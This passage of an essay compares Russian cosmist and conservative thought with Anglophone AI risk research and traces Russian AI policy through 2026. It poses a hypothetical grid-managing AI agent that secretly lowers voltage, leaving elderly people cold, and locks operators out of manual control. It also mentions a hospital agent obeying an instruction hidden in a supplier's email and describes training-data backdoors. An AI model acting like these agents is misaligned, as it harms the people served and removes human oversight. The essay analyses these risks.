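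| Conservatism | Western liberalism and rivalry between nations | Technology and its foreign owners | The Russian state, guided by faith | A strong Russia that keeps its beliefs |
| Anglophone AI risk research | AI that helps to build better AI | The goals and actions of AI systems | Developers and governments | Disputed |

### Four things to control

Fedorov mainly wanted to control nature. The Latecomer quotes him saying "the solar system must be transformed into a controlled economic entity", and describes the huge energy towers he wanted in the Pamir Mountains to regulate the weather. According to Gelland, the writer Maxim Gorky defended this goal on the centenary of Fedorov's birth, saying that freedom without power over nature was like freeing peasants without land. A freed serf without land still had to work for a landlord, just as a free citizen still has to put up with drought and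 disease.

Leon Trotsky, by contrast, thought cosmism came close to abandoning the hard problems on Earth for outer space. This is unfair to Fedorov, who started with the problem of famine, but power over nature does leave political problems unsolved, since whoever ran the towers in the Pamirs would decide which farmers got the rain.

Glushkov, Moiseev and Nazaretyan were more concerned with controlling society, though in very different ways. Alexey Turchin and most English-speaking researchers worry about the machine itself, and Russian conservatives worry about the foreign power that owns it. Western governments share that last fear, and restrict exports of advanced chips partly to stop rivals from building better machines.

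Controlling one of these things can make another harder to control. A country that fears foreign machines has a reason to build its own quickly, which leaves less time to make them safe. A worldwide ban on dangerous machines would need inspectors in every country that could build them, and many governments would regard such inspectors as a foreign power.

### An AI agent on the power grid

Suppose a foreign company's AI agent runs a country's power grid. It decides how much each power station produces and, in a shortage, who loses supply. The company has trained it to minimize the number of disconnected homes. One January evening, demand reaches 100 gigawatts, but the stations can produce only 90. The agent lowers the voltage by a tenth across the country and disconnects nobody. A simple electric heater then gives only 81% of its usual heat (0.9² = 0.81), and old people fall ill in homes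 that still count as connected. The operators try to take over, but the agent has locked the manual controls because they might disconnect somebody by mistake.

The Russian authors did not discuss this case, so the table extends their arguments to it.

| School or author | The danger | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | Cold still kills people | Regulate the weather |
| Glushkov | The agent knows too little about what factories and homes need | Connect it to the plan for the whole economy |
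| Ilyenkov | Officials let a calculation decide who goes cold | Let people argue it out, and use the machine for the sums |
| Moiseev | The agent pursues one target for people with many aims | Set a few limits, such as a minimum voltage |
| Nazaretyan | Leaders who still think in terms of enemies can switch off a city | Build up restraint before automating the grid |
| Transhumanists | People die who might have lived to see ageing cured | Build better machines and more backup power |
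| Alexey Turchin | The army connects the agent to its weapons, and the whole system drifts | Put advanced AI under international control |
| Conservatives | The foreign owner can turn off the heating | Train a Russian model under Russian supervision |
| Anglophone AI risk researchers | The agent pursues a goal nobody intended and resists correction | Improve training and tests, keep a working off switch, or do not build it |

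The conservative remedy would stop the foreign company from cutting off the country, but it would not fix the fault. Russian engineers who trained their own agent to minimise disconnected homes could find it manipulating the voltage in the same way. A foreign agent that did exactly what its makers intended would still leave them able to cut off the country. A government that took both dangers seriously would need its own model and a way to find out what that model had learned to do.

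Moiseev's minimum voltage would have prevented this harm. But the agent might then cut off whole districts and record the cuts as planned maintenance, which does not count either. Each limit works only if somebody thinks of it in advance and the agent obeys it. In the UK AISI replays, a plain prohibition greatly reduced the attacks but did not stop them all.

Ilyenkov's objection would remain even if the agent were perfectly obedient. With ten gigawatts missing, somebody has to choose between closing the aluminium smelters and cutting heat to the suburbs, and no calculation can settle how much a job is worth compared with a warm bedroom. The country can carry out its decision only if the operators can still take over from the agent. English-speaking researchers put control first because they expect future systems to be able to keep operators from taking over. Someone who thinks this unlikely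 has good reason to start with the political question.

### Masters, altered humans or predecessors

One view is that humans exist to master nature. Fedorov held this view, Vernadsky held a calmer version of it, and the Izborsky Club holds it today. Moiseev wanted people to guide nature more than rule it. Many English-speaking authors also belong in this group. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes former US congressman Brad Carson, who wants AI to be "just a tool for us".

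Other authors, including Tsiolkovsky, the Biocosmists, Itskov, Pride and, in his writing on immortality, Alexey Turchin, expect humans to remake themselves into something that lasts longer. Fedorov partly belongs in this group, since his resurrected people would never die again. The Latecomer reports that Fedorov's follower Gorsky imagined re-engineering people into worm-like creatures that could live in deep space. Mantatov and Tutubalin, two philosophers from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, update this tradition in *Sustainable Development, Technological Singularity and Ethics* (2018). They expect a superintelligence to become humanity's ally, extend people's minds and bodies, and fulfil Tsiolkovsky's dream of humanising the cosmos.

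Mantatov and Tutubalin base their confidence on two arguments, that thinking humanity is a natural result of the universe's evolution and that human reason is cunning enough to turn extra intelligence to its own purposes. Neither is convincing. Viruses are also a natural result of evolution, and the second argument assumes that the less intelligent party would stay in charge. But Mantatov and Tutubalin also fear that technocratic "social machines" might oppress people before any superintelligence exists, and they quote Ilyenkov and his co-authors on capitalism as a machine out of control.

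On a third view, humans are a stage that something else may succeed. In Ilyenkov's account, thinking beings die so that new stars, and in time new minds, can form. Panov and colleagues allow that strong AI might evolve separately from humanity, though they do not recommend it. Some English-speaking authors do recommend it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it even if machines displace them from existence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

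Elon Musk's position is less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, though many readers concluded that he was ready to see machines replace them.

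Patriarch Kirill, Dugin and Berdyaev fit none of these groups well. They hold that people exist for the sake of God and that mastery of nature is at best a means. Mantatov and Tutubalin cite the philosopher Vladimir Kutyryov, who calls on people to side with religion against the freedom of technical reason.

The border between remaking humans and replacing them is hard to draw. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the word "successionism" covers only people who want separate machines to take over, and leaves out the many others in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to supplant the human species as long as they themselves become the posthumans. Whether the two positions really differ depends on what makes someone the same person. Itskov's Avatar C would extend his life if copying his mind into a computer preserves him, but if the copy is only a good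 imitation, he will have died and left a successor.

Sutton's argument from inevitability is weak even if his forecast is right. Death has also been inevitable so far, but Fedorov didn't think that was a reason to welcome it. A better argument for succession is that minds matter more than the species that has them, so a happier and wiser kind of being would be a gain. But anyone who accepts this still has to make sure that the successor is happier and wiser. Sutton himself would be disappointed by a machine that filled the Galaxy with paper clips. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) think that today's methods would very likely produce a successor with the wrong goals.

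Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more cautious. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it, but that if climate change or an incurable virus were about to end it, a successor able to carry on that value might be worth having. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of a successor appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and calling replacement heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well be true, but it casts more doubt on the motives for the belief than on the belief itself.

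### Handing over control

Humanity could also survive but lose control of its future. English-speaking authors call this "handover", and they were arguing about it fiercely in late 2026. Teslo reports that the blogger Scott Alexander would give a godlike AI control if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander reasons that a being wiser and kinder than any government would govern better. Teslo doubts that anyone could be sure enough of its kindness, and asks when the rest of humanity would have agreed to such a regime. Fedorov wanted people to be the Earth's crew, and would have objected that Alexander's plan gives them no part in running it.

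Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, which is rough because Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three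 weeks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with what Amodei has said publicly before, but thinks it settles little. The AI safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also reject handover. Barak wants trusted AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that people remain in control. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. He concludes that no laboratory has a workable alternative to handover, and he knows of only one other plan that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligence.

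The English-speaking side therefore has no shared idea of success. Its members mostly agree that a machine with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether one with the right goals should obey people, look after them or replace them.

### Cosmism and longtermism

Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. The philosopher William MacAskill defends it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and many people who work on AI risk accept some version of it. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that what we do now can affect how well they live. The Latecomer compares longtermism with Fedorov's common task.

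Fedorov and MacAskill are alike in some respects. Both deny that a person matters less for living at another time, want people to settle space eventually, and treat the end of the world as something people can prevent. Berdyaev admired Fedorov above all for the idea that human effort could avert the Last Judgement, and longtermists similarly say that it could avert catastrophes from pandemics and AI. Fedorov's followers have an especially strong reason to prevent extinction, because if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to raise the dead.

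But the two views value people in different ways. Longtermists often compare projects by expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the good that success would do. Suppose 100 million people are born each year for the next 800,000 years. That makes 80 trillion future lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 80 million lives. The Latecomer cites an estimate that 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom about 109 billion are dead. A one-in-a-million chance of resurrecting all the dead is worth about 109,000 lives. On these figures, a longtermist with money for one project would choose resurrection only if the money would raise the chance of resurrection by over 700 times as much as it would reduce the risk of extinction.

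Fedorov would have rejected the calculation. He thought a new child does not make up for a dead grandmother, and he wanted people to stop having children and resurrect their parents instead. MacAskill thinks that a flourishing civilisation twice as large is twice as good. If scientists raised 108 billion of the dead and then had to stop, they would have achieved 99% of the possible good by an expected-value calculation. Fedorov would have considered the task unfinished, because he thought everyone who had died must be resurrected.

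They also disagree about haste. MacAskill fears "lock-in", in which a single set of values governs the world for an extremely long time. He puts the chance of this happening this century above 10%, and wants humanity to spend centuries thinking before doing anything irreversible. Fedorov believed he already knew humanity's purpose and wanted everyone to start working towards it. The Latecomer suggests that MacAskill would see the common task as the kind of aim to avoid locking in. Resurrection might have a mixed effect on lock-in. The dead would outnumber the living by about 13 to one and would bring back every belief people have ever held, but with no new generations, those beliefs might change very slowly.

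The Latecomer treats longtermism as a form of utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce the greatest total happiness. This overstates the contrast, since people can care about the far future for other reasons. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people owe something to the earlier generations who built what they now enjoy, and that they should meet this obligation by passing civilisation on. Fedorov would have objected that this benefits later generations rather than the earlier ones to whom the obligation is owed.

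### Russian collectivism and Western individualism

Russian authors often say that the West cares about the individual and Russia about everyone. Filosofia, an encyclopaedia of Russian thought, gives a typical example in its account of Semenova. In her view, existentialism offers each person only a private, symbolic defiance of an absurd world, whereas Fedorov's task would defeat death for all humanity.

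The contrast conflates whose good counts with who has to take part. Fedorov was a collectivist about taking part, since he allowed nobody to stay out. He was almost the opposite about people's good, because he would not give up a single dead person for the benefit of others. Longtermists tend to reverse this. MacAskill says that abolitionism and feminism were "merely" the sum of individual actions, and he expects longtermism to grow the same way, through people who choose to join. But an expected-value calculation adds lives together, so a larger number of strangers can outweigh any particular person.

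The Russian side includes plenty of individualists. The Biocosmists claimed immortality as a personal right, Tsiolkovsky built his ethics on self-interest, and KrioRus sells its services to individual customers. Berdyaev, whom e-flux counts among the religious cosmists, put the freedom of the person above society and the state. Soviet censorship also makes Russian thought look more collectivist than it was, because an author who put the individual first would have struggled to publish.

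Some of the most sweeping collective schemes come from the West. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a mechanism to keep the world's population at a chosen level. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether governments might have to watch everyone constantly if technology let one person destroy civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop building superintelligence, whatever its citizens prefer.

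The contrast does describe the Izborsky Club, which wants a collectivist economy under an authoritarian state, and Itskov's American guest Diamandis, who preferred to leave human evolution to the market. For most of the others, what they think the task requires predicts their position better than their nationality does. A cryonics company can freeze one person while the neighbours choose burial, so the founders of such companies in both Moscow and Michigan can let people decide for themselves. Fedorov and Yudkowsky cannot, because Fedorov believed that his task needed everybody and Yudkowsky believes that a single laboratory could kill everybody.

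## What Russian AI policy takes from these traditions

The president, the government and the state bank Sber make Russia's AI policy, and their statements about it often resemble these traditions. When Vladimir Putin insists that Russia must control its own models, he sounds a little like Glushkov and rather more like Patriarch Kirill. But ministers in South Korea and India say similar things without drawing on either man, so the resemblance doesn't show that Putin's position comes from these traditions.

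### A standard for influence

Three kinds of evidence connect an idea to a policy better than resemblance does. An official document may name its source, someone who already held the idea may have acted on it in office, or the document may use wording so unusual that its drafters are unlikely to have come up with it on their own. In each case, the idea must also be older than the policy.

If a deputy minister proposed a short list of things no AI system may do and left developers free to do the rest, that would be weak evidence of Moiseev's influence. Moiseev recommended this method for the biosphere, but any lawyer might think of it. The evidence would be much stronger if the deputy minister had worked at Moiseev's Computer Centre or used Moiseev's unusual phrase "institutes of agreement".

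The standard will miss officials who picked up an idea from a teacher and never mentioned it. But Russian leaders have openly cited such sources. In 1996 President Boris Yeltsin approved a concept of sustainable development that referred to the future noosphere Vernadsky had predicted. In November 2000 Putin told a business summit in Brunei that Vernadsky's doctrine was in effect the foundation of sustainable development. Vernadsky therefore meets the standard in environmental policy, and his absence from a later document about AI is at least weak evidence that its drafters were not thinking of him.

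### From a remark to schoolchildren to a law

On 1 September 2017 Putin told pupils in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that AI brings threats that are hard to predict, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. The "ruler of the world" line became famous as a threat, though he also promised to share Russian know-how with other countries.

Sberbank, now Sber, drafted the national AI strategy, and its head, German Gref, presented it to Putin in May 2019. Putin approved it that October. Its principles included technological sovereignty, which meant preferring Russian AI where possible. In 2023, at Sber's annual AI Journey conference, Putin complained that Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. He also promised a much more ambitious strategy there, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*, and he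 approved the revision in February 2024. The revised strategy runs to 2030, according to HSE.

Putin linked values to technology most plainly at the 2025 conference. *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (Sputnik, 2025) quotes him as calling dependence on foreign systems "a matter of state, technological, and, I would even say, value-based sovereignty". He also called for a national task force to direct work on generative AI. In April 2026 he met officials and technology companies in the Kremlin. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that he wanted Russian developers to handle every stage of building and training foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), and that the meeting linked AI to national defence. *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (business-magazine.online,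 2026) gives his reasons as competitiveness and technological independence.

A law followed in July. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), it covers large foundation models, which must have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and perform many intellectual tasks at a human level. The parameter threshold is low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. "Sovereign" and "national" models receive state support, such as access to training data, if they process data inside Russia with Russian companies taking part. The government may also restrict sensitive areas, including its own information systems, to these models.

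Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that AI models must comply fully with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Interfax quotes him as saying it was important "to give Russian AI its own color".

### Noosphere, singularity, extinction and loss of control

Neither version of the strategy mentions the noosphere, a singularity or human extinction. The 2019 text comes closest to the last two in a passage on "universal (strong)" AI, a system that could think and adapt as people do. It calls creating such a system a difficult scientific problem and says that solving it might have negative as well as positive consequences, because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI. It does not mention a machine that resists its operators. The 2024 revision defines strong AI as able to adapt to changing conditions without human help. It treats this ability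 as a research goal, although in the argument from Good to Yudkowsky the danger begins with it.

The concern does appear in a less official text, the voluntary code of AI ethics that Sber, Yandex and other Russian companies signed in October 2021. A clause headed "Control of recursive self-improvement" calls for signatories to cooperate in finding out how someone might create strong AI and in preventing the threats it could pose. It also places the use of strong AI under state control.

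The distinctive phrase "recursive self-improvement" is Yudkowsky's usual term for the loop that Good described, not a Russian one. The drafters may have found it through Alexey Turchin, who had translated Yudkowsky years before, but they could just as easily have read the English. The clearest trace of any theory of runaway AI in these documents therefore comes from California. Only the remedy, state control, would have seemed natural to Glushkov or the Izborsky Club.

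### Medvedev on the end of the world

On 14 September 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and current deputy chairman of the Security Council, published a post headed "On AI and the end of the world" (Lenta.ru, *Medvedev Speaks Out on the End of the World*, 2026). He was responding to AI developers who had begun calling for a pause.

In extracts printed in RT's *"The Threat Is More Than Real"* (2026), Medvedev answers that the fears "are real", but that the developers are being disingenuous, since the prospect of AI destroying humanity is "quite hazy". He thinks they are really afraid of being sued for billions if software that runs a large factory or a transport hub makes planes collide or destroys a nuclear power station.

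Vesti quotes him as saying that countries should try to agree on general principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling it. He expected the greed of corporations and the "insatiability of human passions" to prevent this, leaving people to count on the mercy of the victor. He wrote that nobody knows what the "great superintelligence" will be like, but perhaps it will take pity on its parents.

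The two halves fit together poorly. Nobody needs to hope for mercy if extinction is only a vague possibility, and a lawsuit against a superintelligence's makers matters little if it has already won. Medvedev often writes to provoke, so the ending is probably a joke about despair rather than a forecast. Still, a senior official told a large audience that people might lose control to a machine and that nobody could say how it would treat them. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, since he gave no reason to think that a very intelligent machine would be kind.

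Medvedev's post is better evidence of American influence than of Russian, because the one forerunner he named was Elon Musk. Much of the post does resemble the Russian traditions. Fedorov based his ethics on what children owe their parents, and Nazaretyan and Kirill both blamed unrestrained appetites. But the American roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and complaints about greed are common everywhere.

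It did not change policy either. On 28 August, Vesti had reported Medvedev as saying that Russia was using AI for military purposes. He blamed corporations for the failure to regulate AI, but armies also have their own reasons to resist limits.

### The Shenzhen talks

Two months later, the presidents of the three largest nuclear powers had a chance to discuss such principles when Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It was the first time the three had sat down together. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, noted that Xi had called the day before for Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate on AI, and that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline.

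*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) lists the joint declaration's main points as nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. AI is not among them, nor is it among the points listed in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026), which found "more symbolism than substance". Putin conceded that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

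In RT's *Putin Names Safety as the Main Condition for Developing AI* (2026), Putin says that all three leaders had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI so that no security threats arise. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed "superintelligence" and thought that even minimal guardrails would be a good thing. He was describing his separate meeting with Xi, although the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported his remarks under a headline saying that the summit had agreed on guardrails. Putin's remark is evidence only of a shared interest in the subject.

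Putin talked at greater length about democracy. Netscape News' *The Latest* (2026) reports that he wondered aloud whether the liberal order is "really a liberal dictatorship". Dugin could have written the same words, but unlike Dugin, Putin did not connect them with AI. The remark shows that conservative language has a place in his politics, but not that it shapes his view of machines.

### AI Journey, 26 November 2026

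A week later Putin spoke at AI Journey, which Sber holds at its Moscow headquarters. Prime's *Russia Is Betting on Sovereign Foundation AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia should develop such models because they increase the country's technological, industrial and scientific potential. Lenta.ru reports that he also said Russia must avoid a situation where "they press a button on us and everything stops working". This is the conservatives' fear that the owner of the foreign power-grid agent could switch off the heating.

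Another of Putin's statements comes closer to what English-speaking researchers worry about. According to RIA Novosti (2026), he said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. Concern about behaviour goes beyond concern about ownership, since a Russian model can also behave badly. He used the verb *kontrolirovat'*, which, like the related noun *kontrol'*, suggests checking more than steering. His demand would be consistent with a Russian body that tests models before release, a censor who reads their answers, or one body that does both.

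According to Izvestia's summary of the speech (2026), Putin proposed extending the national strategy to 2036. Vedomosti reported that he also called for protecting critical infrastructure from incidents involving AI and thought AI could help Russia overcome its limited population. The magazine Profil (2026) warns about employees who use AI tools at work without telling anyone.

Despite these cautions, Putin wanted more AI soon. Izvestia headed its longer report with his call for mass adoption and noted his warning about the risks of falling behind. Patriarch Kirill, speaking elsewhere the same day, warned that AI might come to regard people as an unnecessary link in production. Both men want Russians in charge of AI, but Putin fears that Russia will have too little of it, while Kirill is worried about its effects on the people who have it.

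### Kovalchuk and "nature-like technologies"

The physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk is the best-documented example of someone who brought an older idea into the Kremlin. He heads the Kurchatov Institute, the country's main nuclear research centre, and his brother Yuri is a banker and one of Putin's closest friends. For years Kovalchuk had promoted "nature-like technologies", machines and processes that copy the way living things use energy and materials. A brain, for instance, runs on roughly 20 watts, while a supercomputer needs millions.

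In September 2015 Putin told the UN General Assembly that the world needed "nature-like technologies" to restore the balance between the biosphere and the technosphere. The phrase was then rare outside Kovalchuk's circle, so both the wording and Kovalchuk's access to Putin suggest that he influenced the speech. In November 2023 Putin signed a decree on developing such technologies.

It is less clear where Kovalchuk got his ideas. His talk of the biosphere recalls Vernadsky, but ecologists commonly used the word by 2015. His larger programme of merging nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science comes from a 2002 report that Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation. Kovalchuk added the social sciences to those four fields.

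Two days after the UN speech, Kovalchuk told the upper house of parliament that science had made it possible to breed a "service human", a subspecies with limited self-awareness that would be easy to manage, and he suggested that Western elites wanted one. His fear resembles Dugin's, but Kovalchuk was promoting the sciences that he thought made such breeding possible.

Kovalchuk's success also did not extend to the AI strategy. Sber drafted it, and its main subjects (data, models, computing power and trained staff) are those of a technology company. His success shows that a Russian scientist with a distinctive phrase and the right friends can get that phrase into a presidential speech, which makes the absence of Vernadsky, Moiseev and Panov from the strategy more telling.

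### Kiriyenko and the methodologists

Sergei Kiriyenko's link to the Moscow Methodological Circle is just as well documented. The philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky (1929–94) led the circle, whose members regarded thinking as a collective activity that people could design and organise. From 1979 they taught this in "organisational activity games", in which engineers and managers spent days analysing a problem and challenging one another's assumptions about it. Kiriyenko took an interest in the method in the 1990s and later employed Shchedrovitsky's son Pyotr as an adviser in the Volga region and at the nuclear corporation Rosatom.

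Since 2016 Kiriyenko has been first deputy head of the presidential administration, in charge of domestic politics. Competitions for future managers and training for governors show his liking for the methodologists' kind of exercise. The "social architects" around the administration also treat society as something experts can design, with AI as an obvious tool, and the methodologists may well have influenced this view.

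Another official, Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration and former economy minister, deals with AI in the economy. President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), the Kremlin's own account, describes Putin touring the exhibition with Oreshkin and Gref. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* records that Oreshkin accompanied Putin again in 2025. Oreshkin and Gref are both economic managers, and neither is known as a pupil of Shchedrovitsky.

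The economist Sergei Glazyev, a member of the Izborsky Club, advised Putin from 2012 to 2019. He was better known in the Kremlin for losing arguments about interest rates than for influencing computing policy. Putin approved Russia's first AI strategy in the month Glazyev left.

### Living longer

On 3 September 2025, as Putin and Xi walked to a military parade in Beijing, an open microphone picked up their conversation. Putin's interpreter said that people could keep transplanting organs, grow younger as they aged and perhaps achieve immortality. Xi replied that some predicted people would live to 150 this century. Both men were 72. Putin later confirmed that they had discussed the subject.

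Commentators quickly thought of Fedorov. The state's interest in the subject includes a national project on health technologies, which began in 2025 and whose planners aim to save 175,000 lives by 2030. The news site Meduza reported in 2024 that officials had urgently asked medical institutes for ideas on slowing ageing, and that a source close to the Kremlin named the physicist Kovalchuk as the main lobbyist. If the source is right, Kovalchuk has brought two of his interests into state policy.

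But the content has little in common with Fedorov's belief that the living have a duty to resurrect their ancestors. Putin and Xi mentioned no such duty, and organ transplants can only help people who are still alive. A government with a shrinking working-age population has an ordinary reason to keep people healthy for longer, and so do two leaders in their seventies who show no sign of retiring. Rich Americans and the Saudi royal family also fund research on ageing.

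### Sanctions, chips, a bank and other countries

Most of the policies that resemble a Russian tradition have a simpler explanation.

| Policy | Tradition it resembles | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian foundation models for sensitive work | Conservative calls for national technology | Fear of losing access, and a state bank that sells such models |
| Models must respect traditional values | Kirill's speech to the Duma | Existing decrees on values, and a general habit of censorship |
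| AI in every ministry and industry | Glushkov's network | Hopes of higher output with fewer workers |
| Research on ageing | Fedorov's common task | A shrinking workforce |

Sanctions explain much of the policy but not its origin, because technological sovereignty was a principle of the strategy three years before the chip restrictions of 2022. There had been earlier warnings, however. The West first imposed sanctions over Ukraine in 2014, and after the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American technology in May 2019, any government on bad terms with Washington could see that it might lose access too.

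Russia's computing targets reflect its chip shortage. The 2024 revision set a target of one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, for the total power of Russia's supercomputers by 2030. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 6.7 × 10¹³ high-precision ones, so the target equals 1,000 to 15,000 of these chips, depending on the kind of operation. Musk's company xAI put 100,000 of them into a single cluster in 2024. According to NEI Magazine, Putin said at AI Journey in 2025 that nuclear energy would let Russia expand its computing power. Russia would still need chips to use that electricity.

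Sber's interests meet the standard for influence more clearly than any philosophy does. The bank drafted the strategy and hosts the conference at which the president announces changes to it. It also develops GigaChat, one of the country's main language models. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls such models niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. A law that lets the government reserve sensitive work for Russian models gives companies like Sber a protected market. While promoting an exhibition stand, Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy, described the bank's AI products as "a declaration of technological sovereignty", according to a-ai.ru.

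Gref may be sincere, since in 2016 he already hoped the digital economy could replace oil and gas. Kiselev thinks it failed to do so because property rights and courts are weak and a small circle holds power, and that the war, sanctions and emigration have made things worse. His argument better explains why Russian AI lags than why the state wants its own AI. The lag and the state's role are connected, though, because companies that cannot compete abroad depend more on state contracts. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026) counts 38 Russian AI companies and describes state-backed funding for start-ups despite sanctions and the brain drain.

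Countries with neither a cosmist tradition nor sanctions like Russia's also support national AI models, so neither is necessary for such a policy. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build sovereign foundation models, India pays for models in its own languages, and a government institute in Abu Dhabi has released its own models since 2023. Russia's demand for national values in AI also has a close parallel in China, whose 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

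The way Russian officials name those values remains distinctive. Grigorenko's phrase comes almost word for word from a decree on "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" that Putin signed in November 2022. The Church and many politicians had promoted this kind of language for years. The wording is good evidence that broad Russian conservatism has influenced AI policy, but it can't be traced to any particular thinker. In January 2025, Kirill claimed that Western AI carries Western values, but Putin had made much the same complaint at AI Journey more than a year earlier. If either influenced the other on this point, the dates suggest that Putin influenced Kirill.

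## What Russian researchers study under the name of AI safety

Grigorenko wants Russian AI models to comply with traditional values. *Testing Laboratories Will Check the Spirituality and Morality of AI* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that the test criteria will come from the digital development ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and FSTEC, the agency that certifies information-protection products. Having two security agencies help set moral criteria seems less odd in Russian, where the usual name for the field is the *bezopasnost'* of AI, a word that means both "safety" and "security".

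### Safety and security in one word

The Russian word *bezopasnost'* (безопасность), literally "being without danger", means both security and safety. It is the B in KGB, and factories use it for workplace safety rules. English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish security, which is protection against attackers, from safety, which also covers harm that a system causes when nobody attacks it.

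The Russian word *bezopasnost'* means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover AI failures with very different causes. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders ten times too much of a drug. It may have followed an instruction that a thief hid in a supplier's email, or its training may have rewarded it for never letting stocks run out. A Russian speaker can call either one a failure of *bezopasnost'*, but a laboratory that tests the agent only by attacking it will probably find the first fault and may well miss the second.

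In practice, security often comes first. HSE's brief *How to Make the Development and Use of AI Safer* (2024) opens with cybercrime and data leaks, and the FinTech Association put the English words "AI Security" on its report about the *bezopasnost'* of AI in finance. Arutyun Avetisyan, director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming (ISP), writes in his lecture slides *System Programming and Technologies for Creating Trusted Systems* (2025) that trustworthiness in this context equals *bezopasnost'*.

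Avetisyan's slides also quote the American open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its goals for AI systems included making them "aligned" and "loyal". The Russian version on the slide translates "aligned" with a word meaning "free of contradictions" and omits "loyal". It therefore loses the word that English-speaking researchers use for their central problem, though one translation proves little about a whole country.

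The double meaning can't be the whole explanation. German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* also mean both safety and security, and both countries have researchers who work on alignment. English has separate words, yet Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Avetisyan himself says that cybersecurity is only part of making AI trustworthy. One of his examples, a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, involved no hacking.

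### The trusted AI centre and the consortium

Most state-backed work is called "trusted AI". ISP opened a research centre for it in 2021 with support from the economy ministry, as Avetisyan (2024) explains in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence"). Oseledets, Khachay and colleagues (2023) argued in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* that existing tools for writing secure software cannot deal with the new threats. According to Avetisyan, this is because what a model has learned is stored in its parameters, so an inspector cannot find it by reading the program code. Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS* lists 548 publications by 293 authors for the centre.

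Much of this work concerns attacks such as backdoors. An attacker adds a small mark to a few training photos and labels them all "bird". The trained model recognises ordinary photos correctly but calls anything with the mark a bird. Inspecting a sample of the photos is little help, because if 200 out of 100,000 carry the mark, a random check of 100 has only an 18% chance of finding one. One defence is to remove neurons that rarely become active, since these may respond to the mark.

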